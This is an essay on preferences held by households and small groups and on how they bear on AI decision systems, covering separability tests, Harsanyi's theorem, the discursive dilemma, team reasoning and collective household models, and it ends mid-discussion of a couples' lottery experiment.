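# Aligning AI decisions with preferences that exist only at the household or group level

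## What is a group-level preference, and when does adding up the parts fail?

A group-level preference is a ranking of outcomes that a household, team or other small group holds, or that an observer attributes to it, where each outcome covers every member at once. Parents choosing schools for two children have one, as do a couple deciding who stays late on which evening and a laboratory deciding what to buy with this year's money. Software now makes or shapes many such decisions when it assigns daycare places, draws up timetables, recommends films or plans trips. Much of this software uses information about one person at a time.

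Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, often considers either a single user or the whole of humanity. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), argues that this leaves out everything in between, and gives the example of a domestic robot serving two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The post is concerned with conflict among the five, who want different things. But even family members who agree completely may get an outcome that none of them wants if a system asks about each part of the outcome separately and adds up the answers.

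The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent, individual or collective, ranks X above Y. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that the preferred outcome gets the higher number. If the numbers record only the order, any other numbers in the same order work equally well. Saying that the gap between X and Y is twice the gap between Y and Z requires more information, which economists usually get from choices between gambles.

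A joint outcome is a full description of what happens to every member of the group. A partial description can leave a preference ambiguous. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who says she prefers a dog to a cat may mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. "We'd prefer school B for Ben" is also incomplete, because it leaves out where Ben's sister goes.

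### Ana and Ben

Suppose a family has two children, Ana and Ben, and there are two schools, A and B, with room for both children at either. Ana's place is worth 6 to the family at A and 4 at B. Ben's is worth 3 at A and 4 at B. A split placement, with the children at different schools, costs the family 3 on the same scale: two school runs, two calendars, two sets of parents' evenings. With Ana's school written first, the four joint outcomes come out like this:

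| Joint outcome | Ana's place | Ben's place | Split cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| AB | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| BA | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| BB | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

A system that places the children one at a time sends Ana to A, because 6 beats 4, and Ben to B, because 4 beats 3. The family gets AB, worth 7, which is worse than having both children at A or both at B. Each step is correct, and all four ratings are accurate. The two chosen ratings add up to 10, but they leave out the 3 points the family loses when the children are separated, because that loss isn't a fact about either child's place alone.

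This is a coupling, meaning that the value of one part of a joint outcome depends on another part. Moving Ben from A to B lowers the total from 9 to 7 if Ana is at A, but raises it from 4 to 8 if she is at B. So which school is better for Ben depends on where Ana is going. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which a voter wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. She cannot sensibly vote on the ham until she knows the result of the pineapple vote.

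There is a simple test for a coupling. Add the values of the two joint placements and subtract the values of the two split ones:

U(AA) + U(BB) − U(AB) − U(BA) = 9 + 8 − 7 − 4 = 6

This sum adds each child's rating of each school once and subtracts it once, so the individual ratings cancel and leave twice the split cost. If the values are separable, meaning that the value of a joint outcome is the sum of the values of its parts, the test gives 0. The result can also be negative, for example with twins who do better apart. With more children or more schools, the same test works on any two children and any two schools for each, holding everyone else's place fixed.

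A coupling does not always make choosing child by child fail. If the split cost is *c* instead of 3, AB is worth 10 − *c*, against 9 for AA and 8 for BB. Choosing child by child still finds the best outcome when *c* is below 1. Between 1 and 2 it gives a worse outcome than AA, and above 2 it gives a worse outcome than both AA and BB. At *c* = 0.5 the test gives 1, so the coupling is real, but the family ranks the four outcomes in the same order as it would with no split cost: AB, AA, BB, BA. A ranking alone therefore can't reveal this coupling; detecting it requires utilities whose gaps are meaningful. At *c* = 3 the coupling changes the order itself, so no order-preserving rescaling of the utilities can hide it.

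*The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) recounts that economists near the end of the nineteenth century usually valued a basket of goods by adding up the values of its contents. Irving Fisher recognised in 1892 that this could fail when goods complement or replace each other, as when a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one. In the 1940s Sono defined a notion of separability for groups of goods, and Leontief and Samuelson independently showed when adding is legitimate. Roughly, if two options share a component, the preference between them must not depend on what that component is. With at least three components and some technical assumptions, this condition yields a utility that is a sum of the components' values. Ana and Ben's family violates the condition because it prefers AA to AB but BB to BA, even though only Ben moves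 in each comparison.

Adding up the parts may not fail very often among voters. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles* reports that people's preferences on different issues are separable more often than not, even for issues as close as abortion access and welfare payments to families with children. When preferences are not separable, a referendum on several questions can end in a combination that appears on no voter's ballot, according to a proof cited in *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018). *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) draws on the same literature to discuss learning from people's answers, and argues that part-by-part voting rests on the wrong model of what people want when their preferences are inseparable. Adding up is therefore a decent default for public questions but a much worse one for families, because family decisions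 more often depend on each other, as when two people need the same car at the same time.

The Ana and Ben arithmetic is also close to a model economists have fitted to real data. *Daycare Matching with Siblings* (Kuno, Moriwaki and Takenami, 2026) models a family's utility as the sum of the two children's utilities, minus the commuting distance, minus a fixed penalty if the children attend different facilities. For families in the Japanese city of Koriyama, the estimated penalty is equivalent to 4.61 kilometres of commuting, on top of the extra driving.

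### By parts or by persons

We can break down a family's preference by the parts of the outcome (Ana's school and Ben's school) or by the people who hold the preference (the mother's ranking and the father's ranking). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes between combining aspects of a building design, such as cost and fire safety, and combining the wishes of people planning a holiday together.

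Suppose both parents agree with the table above. Each ranks AA first, so the household's preference is the one each parent already has, and there is no need to posit a separate family mind. The preference breaks down trivially by person, but it doesn't break down by part. The two breakdowns are easy to confuse in this example because the parts carry the children's names, which makes splitting the decision by child look like splitting it by person. But the parents do the ranking, and the penalty of 3 falls on the adults who do the driving.

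Suppose each parent rates each child's places separately in a survey, and we average the answers. Both parents give 6 and 4 for Ana, and 3 and 4 for Ben, so AB wins. Counting the mother's answers double or taking a vote for each child would also pick AB, because the parents agree on every rating. An aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one choice, cannot recover information the survey didn't collect. If each parent rates the four joint outcomes instead, even a simple average picks AA.

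A household's preference can be unclear even when the parts add up. For example, a couple may be choosing a sofa and a phone contract, where neither purchase changes the value of the other. If the partners disagree about both, what "the household" prefers depends on whose wishes count for more. Asking better questions about combinations wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

### Four sources of group-level preferences

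People use phrases like "what the family wants" or "what the team wants" for at least four different things.

The simplest case is when one member's utility depends on what another member does. A free evening is worth more to each spouse if the other is also free, even if neither is generous. *Togetherness in the Household* (Cosaert, Theloudis and Verheyden, 2021) builds this into a collective model, which gives each household member a separate utility and assumes that they reach an efficient compromise. In Dutch data on working couples with young children, the version that separates time together from time alone passed the paper's consistency test in 67% of cases, compared with 6% for the classical version. Some of that gap may arise because a richer model is less likely to fail the test. Households in the study would give up at least €1.22 an hour, about a tenth of the average wage, to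 turn private leisure into joint leisure.

A change in the law gives evidence that depends less on the model. Goux, Maurin and Petrongolo (2014), in *Worktime regulations and spousal labor supply*, studied the French reduction of the working week, which cut affected employees' hours by about two a week without changing their earnings. Husbands of affected women cut their own work by about half an hour a week, while wives of affected men barely changed their hours. The husbands' response fits a taste for shared free time, but if both spouses had that taste, wives should have responded too, so something else probably contributed as well.

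Shared equipment at work produces the same structure. Say a microscope is worth 4 to each member of a laboratory team, a camera that mounts on it is worth nothing on its own, and the pair is worth 9. With "buy" and "don't buy" in place of the two schools, the test gives 9 + 0 − 4 − 0 = 5. For a second microscope, the result might well be negative. If one is worth 4 and two are worth 5, the test gives 5 + 0 − 4 − 4 = −3. A team's output can also depend on how its parts combine. Kling's *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms* quotes the two economists' account of team production, in which the members' inputs "do not yield identifiable, separate products which can be summed".

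A shared budget limits what a team can buy without changing what it wants, so it isn't a coupling, though it is easy to mistake for one. If the team can afford only one of two machines, buying the microscope rules out the centrifuge, even when the value of each doesn't depend on the other. A planning program can account for this once someone enters the budget. The microscope and its camera do affect each other's value, so someone has to ask the team about the combination before the program can account for it.

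People also care how others fare. A mother may want the father to keep his Tuesday football even though she loses an evening, and a nurse may want the colleague with a newborn to have Christmas off. Cosaert and Lu point out that household economics work with the collective model tends to assume a person would pay nothing for a spouse's consumption or leisure. *Measuring the willingness-to-pay for others' consumption* (2017) proposes a way to estimate this willingness to pay from group decisions and applies it to children deciding together. The method uses one parameter for altruism and another for dislike of inequality.

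Plain concern for others and dislike of unequal treatment have different effects on adding up. Suppose a manager values two colleagues' bonuses equally, so that two bonuses are worth 2 to her, one is worth 1, and none is worth 0. The test gives 0, because plain concern puts weight on someone else's part of the outcome without making the value of one part depend on another. If she also dislikes unequal treatment, we subtract *b* whenever only one colleague gets a bonus. The test then gives 2*b*, which is equivalent to the split cost. Plain concern causes a different problem when a system sums over persons. If the mother rates the football evening highly for the father's sake and he rates it highly for his own, the sum counts his enjoyment twice.

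Other preferences form only through negotiation. A family deciding whether to move to another city for a job, or a department dividing its training budget, can lack a settled ranking until its members discuss the options. *PEMAND* (2026) builds on this idea in a framework that simulates household decisions with language-model agents, which exchange preferences, coordinate constraints and resolve conflicts until they converge. The framework assumes that families work this way but does not prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a ranking that have exactly one resolution, which more thought or more questions would uncover, from gaps that have several, where it is open how the ranking will turn out. A family that has not yet thought about the move may have the first kind of gap, and a good survey could close it. But if the family's ranking depends on who speaks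 first at dinner, a survey taken beforehand cannot reveal it.

The last source is an aim that the group holds as an agent. For example, a family may keep its farm going for a fifth generation even though every living member would privately rather sell. A research team's founding charter may commit it to publishing its failed experiments, whoever is on the staff. Such an aim can outlast everyone who first agreed to it, and philosophers dispute whether it is literally a preference.

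Most of the measurements are of couplings in members' own utilities, and fewer are of concern for others. There is less evidence on negotiated preferences, and the case for group aims rests mainly on argument. Even with good data, researchers often cannot tell a coupling from concern for others. Kuno and colleagues give each family a single utility function and suspect that the split penalty comes from clashing schedules and uncoordinated communication between facilities, but some of it could equally come from parents minding that a younger child misses an older one. The distinction doesn't affect where to place Ana and Ben, since AA is the best placement either way, but it matters when asking which family members a split harms.

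## Do any preferences belong to a group and not to its members?

A family that keeps its farm although every living member would rather sell seems to have a preference that none of its members has. The philosopher Anthony Quinton would have denied this, because he wrote in the 1970s that talk of a group's attitudes is an indirect way of talking about its members' attitudes. On his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) quotes the passage to argue against it.

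Describing outcomes jointly strengthens Quinton's side, because anything a member cares about can then go into that member's own ranking of joint outcomes. Ana and Ben's split cost, for example, is already in each parent's ranking. If no member cares about something, it is hard to see why the group should. A group's ranking then looks like the output of a rule, such as a vote or a bargain, applied to the members' rankings.

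### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi turned a version of this thought into a theorem. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, deals with preferences over prospects, which are gambles that give each joint outcome a probability. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences over prospects obey the axioms of expected utility. Roughly, the ranking is complete, has no cycles or sudden jumps, and doesn't change when we mix the same third prospect into both of the prospects compared.
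2. The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

It follows that the group ranks prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + constant

The core of the proof uses Pareto indifference, by which two prospects that give every member the same expected utility have the same value for the group. The group's value therefore depends only on the members' utilities. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the group's, because the group also obeys the axioms. With a biased coin, both are averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. A function of the members' utilities that always preserves these averages is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

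Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using only weighted sums when an AI system's decisions affect several people. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* illustrates the theorem with friends who score restaurants and go to the one with the highest total. The friends are adding by persons, since each score is for a dinner that everyone shares, so the example does not show adding by parts, which the theorem does not justify.

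The theorem also barely constrains the weights. These three premises alone don't require them to be equal, or even positive. Two couples with identical tastes could rank the same flats differently because one weighs the partners 50–50 and the other 80–20. Something outside the theorem, such as who earns more, has to explain the difference.

### Three claims

When people say that a group's preferences are its own, they may mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

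- The group's preference is not a simple sum of its members' preferences.
- It is not any fixed function of its members' preferences.
- It could differ while all the members' attitudes, including their beliefs and commitments, stayed the same.

Unless we hold the rule for combining attitudes fixed, even the strongest claim becomes trivially true, because a family that votes and a family that defers to the grandmother can reach different decisions from identical opinions. List argues in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that for the simplest summaries of opinion, such as a majority view, there is no fact about what the group thinks until someone picks a rule, which is compatible with Quinton's view.

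Someone who wants only the weakest claim can reject Harsanyi's second premise. Suppose a couple has one concert ticket, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other, and they prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either partner outright. No weighted sum of their utilities can produce this ranking, because the toss is worth the average of the two weights, and an average can't exceed the larger of them. But the ranking is still a function of the partners' utilities, since it follows from maximizing the lower of their two expected utilities. And if the partners themselves value a fair procedure, their utilities can include that value, and a weighted sum may work again.

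A defender of irreducible group preferences has to reject Pareto indifference, which implies that a group can't prefer one prospect to another unless at least one member has a preference between them. The farming family example goes further, because its members all want to sell rather than being indifferent.

### Inconsistent majorities

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group which reasons must sometimes accept what its members reject. Suppose a mother, a father and a grandmother agree that they should take a new flat if, and only if, it is near enough to the school and they can afford it. They judge the matter like this, in a pattern that List gives with the letters p and q:

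| | Near enough? | Affordable? | Take the flat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Father | Yes | No | No |
| Grandmother | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent but the majority's aren't, a problem called the discursive dilemma. If the family votes on the flat itself, it turns the flat down. If it votes on the two reasons and lets the decision follow, it takes the flat, against the wishes of two of the three.

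In a more extreme case from Pettit, three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three would vote against the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the company votes on each condition separately, it makes a sacrifice that every owner opposes.

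Pettit argues from these cases that some groups have minds of their own. A group with a purpose has to make judgements about how to pursue it, and over time those judgements bear on one another. If the group decides each question by majority vote, its judgements can become inconsistent. A group that tolerates this can't pursue its purpose effectively, and neither its members nor outsiders will take it seriously. So it must sometimes let its earlier judgements or its reasons override a vote. A group that reliably does this forms attitudes, keeps them consistent and acts on them. Pettit sees no good reason to call this a mere appearance of agency. He concludes that the group's judgement must be its own, since it can contradict every member's.

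Changing the voting rule doesn't easily solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, treats members equally, and decides every proposition in the same way, based only on the votes on that proposition. Alexander and Morley (2021) reply in *Accounting for groups* that these conditions don't describe how groups judge or how they should judge.

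*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) disputes the last step instead. Pettit's workers don't personally believe that the company should make the sacrifice, but they may hold some weaker attitude towards that judgement, such as being willing to let it stand as the company's view. If so, the group's judgement may depend on its members' attitudes to that same proposition. The paper concludes that we can't validly infer that a judgement doesn't reduce to the members' attitudes just because few members believe it. Pettit's side can answer that the workers are willing to let the judgement stand only because their votes on the reasons produced it, so we need to know those votes to predict what they will let stand.

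According to *Group agency and supervenience*, a rational group's judgement on one proposition depends on its members' judgements across many propositions. This supports the claim that a group's preference is not a function of its members' preferences on the same question. It doesn't support the strongest claim, that a group's preference is independent of its members' judgements altogether, because once the rule for combining those judgements is fixed, the complete set of them determines the group's.

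The argument is also mainly about judgements and only secondarily about preferences. Pettit extends it to intentions, since a company that judges in favour of the sacrifice will set out to make it, but he concedes that such a group either intends something or doesn't, and has no degrees of desire. It therefore has no utilities for gambles, and Harsanyi's second premise doesn't apply to it. The workers also disagree about facts, whereas everybody in Harsanyi's theorem uses the same probabilities. If the three workers agreed about the danger and the equipment, their votes on the reasons could no longer conflict with their vote on the sacrifice.

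In a real family, the dilemma may also disappear because people anticipate it. Suppose the father thinks the flat is near enough but doesn't want it. If he knows that the family will vote on the reasons, he can say that it is too far away. The grandmother already says so, which makes this the majority view, and the family can turn the flat down without inconsistency. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the idea that the dilemma commits social science to group minds. It finds no discontinuity between group and member attitudes, and treats the dilemma as a problem of institutional design. Courts and committees sometimes vote on their reasons separately, but families hardly ever do, so the dilemma is an argument about what a group could be like and weaker evidence about households.

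### Asking what we should do

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold looked for the difference in how people reason when they act together. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes a puzzle of Bacharach's in which two people each click on A or B. If both click A, each receives £100, and if both click B, each receives £1. If they click different letters, neither receives anything. Games of this form are called Hi-Lo, and in the table the first player's payoff comes first:

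| | Second player clicks A | Second player clicks B |
|---|---|---|
| First player clicks A | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| First player clicks B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players should clearly click A, but standard game theory can't derive this, as Gold and Sugden (2007) explain in *Theories of Team Agency*. In that theory, a player looks for a best reply, the action that does best given what she expects the other player to do. If she thinks the other will click A with probability *p*, then A is worth 100*p* to her and B is worth 1 − *p*, so A is better whenever *p* is above 1/101.

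That threshold is very low, but she still needs a reason to think that *p* exceeds it. Knowing that the other player is rational doesn't give her one. A rational player will click A if he expects her to click A, and B if he expects her to click B, and what he expects depends on what he thinks she expects. If each player is sure that the other will click B, both do best by clicking B.

In team reasoning, each player instead asks "What should we do?" She compares the four pairs of actions and finds that the two of them do best if both click A. She then does her part by clicking A, without having to guess what the other player will do. This works only if it is common knowledge that both players think of themselves as a team, that both want what is best for it, and that one pair of actions is uniquely best.

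Making the players altruistic doesn't achieve the same thing. If each adds the other's money to her own, the payoffs become 200 and 2, and the puzzle is unchanged. Gold and Sugden show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 and mutual defection gives each 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both players care only about the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 8, mutual defection 6, and a mixed pair 5. This turns the game into a kind of Hi-Lo, in which defecting is no longer always best but each player should still defect if she expects the other to.

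*Testing team reasoning* reports that virtually everyone chooses the better option in Hi-Lo experiments, though it calls the evidence "little". Rivals to team reasoning make the same prediction. For example, a player who assumes that the other clicks at random expects £50 from A and 50p from B, so she clicks A without thinking about a team. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain such a transparently simple choice by assuming that people are not fully rational. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that the choice can be rational for someone who identifies with the group. The case for team reasoning therefore depends more on what counts as a good reason for choosing A than on how many people choose it.

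Whether team reasoning favours cooperation also depends on how many people do it. In Bacharach's theory, someone may or may not see a situation as a problem "for us", and a careful team reasoner allows for the chance that the other player doesn't. Suppose each player of the Prisoner's Dilemma above sees it that way with probability *q*, and otherwise defects. The expected team payoff is 6 − 2*q* + 4*q*² if players who think as "we" cooperate, and 6 if they defect, so cooperation is the better plan only if *q* is above one half. Spouses are presumably more likely to meet that condition than strangers in a laboratory.

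Team reasoning doesn't require the pair to want anything that its members don't. In Hi-Lo the team's ranking is the same as each player's, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is an average. Team reasoning adds a way of getting from preferences to actions. It can support a claim about preferences if we define preferences by behaviour. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes one such definition, in which a team preference is a ranking "revealed in the team's decisions". On that definition, two couples with identical individual payoffs may have different team preferences because only one couple thinks as "we", so a team's preference is not a function of its members' individual preferences. But team reasoning still doesn't support the strongest claim, because whether a person thinks as "we" is one of her own attitudes.

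### Joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert traces group attitudes to commitments that people make to one another. As Gold and Sugden describe her theory, people who openly exchange commitments form a "plural subject", and each is then obliged to uphold "our" attitudes. Gilbert thinks this obligation follows from what a commitment is, without any extra moral rule. She can interpret the question "Would you like to dance?" as the first step towards a joint commitment, while Bacharach interprets it as an attempt to get the other person to think as "we".

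Suppose a couple agreed to give his parents lunch every Sunday. Two years later both would rather stay in bed, but neither has said so. If she doesn't turn up one week, he can complain, and saying she had stopped wanting to do it is a weak excuse. The couple still has the plan, which explains why they keep buying a chicken on Saturdays, even though it doesn't match what either of them wants. On Gilbert's account, the attitude behind the plan therefore belongs to the two of them together.

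Michael Bratman's rival account builds shared intentions out of individual ones, without adding any subject beyond the individuals. In Pettit's summary, two people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends this because the other does too, and all of this is openly known between them. They must also be ready to fit their separate plans together, as two people singing a duet adjust to each other. Bratman's account can handle the Sunday lunches, because people often intend to do things they don't want to do, such as going to the dentist. The right to complain could come from an ordinary promise.

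Reducing joint intentions to individual ones can leave too much out. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed, roughly, that people have a joint intention when each intends to do a part and expects the others to do theirs. Gold and Sugden object with a game in which one player habitually grabs a resource and the other habitually backs down to avoid a fight. Each does a part and expects the other to do theirs, but they aren't acting together in any meaningful sense. Bratman's condition that each intends that *we* do it seems to exclude this case. Gilbert's supporters can still reply that two people might meet all of Bratman's conditions without having bound themselves, so that either could drop out without wronging the other, which married people can rarely do.

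But that difference concerns what the partners owe each other. A builder and a customer who both regret their contract can still be bound by it until they cancel it, and nobody concludes that the pair prefers the extension. A commitment can keep a plan going after the wants behind it have gone, so the plan is not a function of present wants. To show that the couple *prefers* the lunches, Gilbert's side would need to explain why the commitment amounts to a ranking and not just a duty. Pettit has a different objection to both accounts. People can share many intentions in either way and still have intentions that contradict each other, and Pettit doesn't count such a group as an agent.

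### Irreducibly social goods

Charles Taylor's essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", collected in *Philosophical Arguments* (1995), is about goods and not directly about preferences. It argues against the idea that whatever is good about a society can be broken down into what is good for each of its members. A flood wall does fit that idea, because it protects each house separately even though nobody can build it alone.

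In Taylor's view, a shared culture is different. Frankness between friends, for example, is a good thing, and it is possible only where people share an understanding of what counts as frank and what counts as rude. No one can have that understanding alone, just as no one can have a language alone. If frankness is good, the shared understanding that makes it what it is must be good too. Taylor says this understanding is not just a tool for producing frankness, in the way that the wall is a tool for keeping houses dry, because frankness without it would be something else. So this good can't be divided into a share for each friend.

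Rothfork's teaching notes on the essay, *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*, connect it to the dispute over abolishing federal welfare programmes in the United States, many of which began in response to the Great Depression. One can value such a programme for the money each household receives, and also for the understanding among citizens that they won't let each other go destitute, which isn't distributed to households separately.

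An individualist can accept nearly all of Taylor's argument. A family's dialect may exist only between its speakers, but each of them can still prefer that they all keep speaking it. Harsanyi's first premise allows this preference because it doesn't limit what members may care about. On this view, Taylor has identified preferences about something social, but they still belong to individuals.

Taylor's view is easier to defend if the dispute is about value. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* follows the philosopher John Broome in reading the theorems that way. On this reading, Pareto indifference is the premise that if two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. Suppose the grandchildren have all switched to the national language, live just as well and don't miss the dialect. A defender of Taylor may say that something good has been lost, and so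 reject the premise. An opponent will ask whom it was good for. The defender would naturally answer, "For us, as the people who spoke it", but the two sides disagree about whether there is such an "us" over and above each speaker.

Taylor's argument supports the claim that a group's good is not a sum of separate shares. If the defender is right about the dialect, the group's good is not even determined by what is good for each member. But something can be good for a family without the family preferring it, so neither result settles who holds the family's preferences.

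### When only the past differs

The strongest claim requires two groups whose preferences differ although nothing in their members' minds does. Such a difference is most likely to come from the groups' histories. Pettit describes a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September a majority also wants to spend more on everything else, although each member's own views are consistent. If the party wants to stay consistent, it has to reject this extra spending, whereas a party whose members had the same opinions about all three policies could accept it if it had never made the March promise.

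The members of the two parties have the same opinions about policy but different beliefs about the past. The first party's members know about the promise, and enough of them think that it binds the party. If everyone had forgotten the promise and the only record of it lay in a drawer, that difference would disappear, and the two parties would behave identically until someone opened the drawer. It is hard to see how the forgotten promise could be part of what the party wants by Pettit's own test, which looks at how a group forms its attitudes and acts on them. On Gilbert's account, the members might still be under an obligation, but it would not explain anything they do.

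History therefore supports the strongest claim only if a preference can exist without guiding anybody. The farming family's case can be explained without such a preference. Its members want to sell, but they also think they owe it to earlier generations to keep the land, or at least that nobody in the family has the standing to give it up. Both attitudes belong to the members. If a researcher asks each member whether they would like to sell, they will all truthfully say yes. To find out why the farm isn't on the market, the researcher has to ask what they think the family has promised.

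## Do real households choose as one person, or as a sum of persons?

Surveys of household spending usually record what a household bought, but not which member wanted it. Economists who use this data have often assumed that a household behaves like one person with one fixed utility function, an assumption called the unitary model. It is harmless if all members want the same things, or if one of them always decides. It also leads to two predictions that can turn out to be false.

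Income pooling means that only the household's total income affects what it buys. If a wife's pay goes up by €100 a month and her husband's goes down by €100, a unitary household keeps buying exactly the same things. Write qᵢ for the quantity of good i that the household buys, and y₁ and y₂ for the partners' incomes. Then for every good:

∂qᵢ/∂y₁ = ∂qᵢ/∂y₂

Slutsky symmetry is about prices. Suppose bus tickets go up by a penny, the household gets just enough money to make up for it, and it buys two more litres of petrol a year. If petrol then goes up by a penny a litre, with the same kind of compensation, the household must buy two more bus tickets. With pⱼ for the price of good j and x for total spending, the compensated response of good i to price j is:

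sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ · ∂qᵢ/∂x

The first term is the ordinary response to the price change, and the second adds the effect of the compensation. The prediction is sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ.

This follows from having a single utility function. Let e be the least money the household needs to stay at its current utility. The rate at which e rises with the price of petrol is the amount of petrol the household buys, and the same goes for bus tickets. Both cross-effects are therefore the same second derivative of e, taken in a different order.

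### A weight that moves

The collective model keeps the members' utilities separate and assumes only that the household's choice is efficient, meaning that no other affordable choice would make one member better off without making another worse off. In the version that Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, set out for a couple, the household maximises

μ · u₁ + u₂

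where μ is the Pareto weight, or how much the first partner's utility counts relative to the second's. This looks like Harsanyi's weighted sum, but μ can change with prices, with income, and with what economists call distribution factors. These alter the partners' bargaining positions without altering their tastes or their budget. Divorce laws are an example.

Suppose that Ana and Ben's mother does all the school runs, so sending the children to different schools lowers the value of a placement by 3 for her and by nothing for their father. The parents still value each child's place equally. Sending both children to A is worth 9 to each parent, while the split placement AB is worth 7 to her and 10 to him. If her weight in the household's decision is *w* and his is 1 − *w*, the household values AA at 9 and AB at 10 − 3*w*. With equal weights, it chooses AA, by 9 to 8.5. If she gives up her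 job and her weight falls to a quarter, it chooses AB, by 9.25 to 9.

The household's ranking has reversed, although neither parent's preferences have changed. The coupling, which is 6*w* by the test from the first section, also falls from 3 to 1.5 when she stops working. If a school system had measured this family's split cost a year earlier, its figure would now be wrong.

Prices can move the weight too, and this is what breaks Slutsky symmetry. For any fixed weight, the household behaves like one person, so its compensated responses, σᵢⱼ, are symmetric. The responses that economists can observe include an extra term:

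sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + aᵢvⱼ

Here vⱼ is how far a compensated rise in price j moves the weight, and aᵢ is how much purchases of good i change when the weight moves. Suppose a rise in bus fares shifts the weight enough to cut book purchases by 2 and raise purchases of fishing tackle by 1. If a rise in train fares shifts the weight three times as far, it must cut book purchases by 6 and raise tackle purchases by 3, on top of the ordinary responses. All the extra effects pass through one number, the weight, however many goods there are. A table of such proportional effects is called rank one, so the collective model's condition for couples is "symmetric plus rank one".

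With three decision makers there are two relative weights, and the extra table can have rank two. In principle, this lets economists count the people who have a say. If the purchases of two parents and a teenager fit the rank-two condition but not the rank-one condition, the parents aren't deciding alone. But purchases that fit the rank-one condition don't show that the parents are deciding alone, because a teenager's influence may push purchases in the same direction as one parent's. Browning and colleagues point out that the condition rules out nothing once there are as many decision makers as categories of goods in the data.

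### Canadian couples and singles

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied these tests to a series of Canadian spending surveys. They rejected Slutsky symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. They also rejected income pooling for couples. They did not reject any of the collective model's conditions they tested on the couples.

The singles' results are evidence that crude data or a faulty method did not cause the rejection, because we would expect either problem to affect the singles too. The couples' success on the collective conditions is weaker evidence, because a test with little power can fail to reject a false model. Munro (2015), in *Intra-household Experiments*, cites simulations by Agüero in which it was hard to identify the correct household model from the kind of data economists typically use. The 1998 test also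 assumed a particular mathematical form for demand, which may be wrong.

Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, avoids assuming such a form and tests the assumption, made in many applications of the collective model, that people in couples have the same kinds of preferences as single people. The test replaces each spouse with a single person whose spending reveals their tastes, then checks whether the couple's purchases still make sense as an efficient compromise. If preferences are stable, there should be enough singles of each type to account for the couples. Hubner rejects this assumption in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. People's tastes may change when they move in together, or people with certain tastes may be more likely to pair up. Either way, surveying single people and averaging their preferences is a risky way to work out what a couple wants.

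Spending data can't always distinguish the two models. *Intra household Risk Sharing* (2026) notes that they are equivalent when a couple shares all its consumption and the partners are fully committed to their arrangement. The weights on the partners' utilities then stay fixed, and a fixed weighted sum of two utility functions over the same goods is itself a utility function. So a household's spending can pass every test for a single decision-maker even when its two members want different things.

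### Lotteries for two

Experimenters can ask each partner separately and then ask the couple, which a spending survey doesn't do. Bateman and Munro, in *An experiment on risky choice amongst households*, recruited 76 couples in and around Norwich in 2002 and 2003. The partners went into separate rooms and chose between pairs of lotteries that paid stated sums to each of them. Still apart, they predicted each other's choices. Then they came together and chose as a couple. The experimenters drew one question at random for each couple and paid out the result, which averaged just under £17 a person.

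The couples were more cautious when they chose together than when the partners chose alone. In one task, a partner could have £20 for certain, or a gamble with a 50% chance of £20, a 30% chance of £40 and a 20% chance of nothing. About half of those choosing alone took the certain £20, compared with 64% of couples. When the choice was between £20 for certain for one partner and a 60% chance of £40 for the other, about 78% of those choosing alone took the safe option, compared with 94% of couples.

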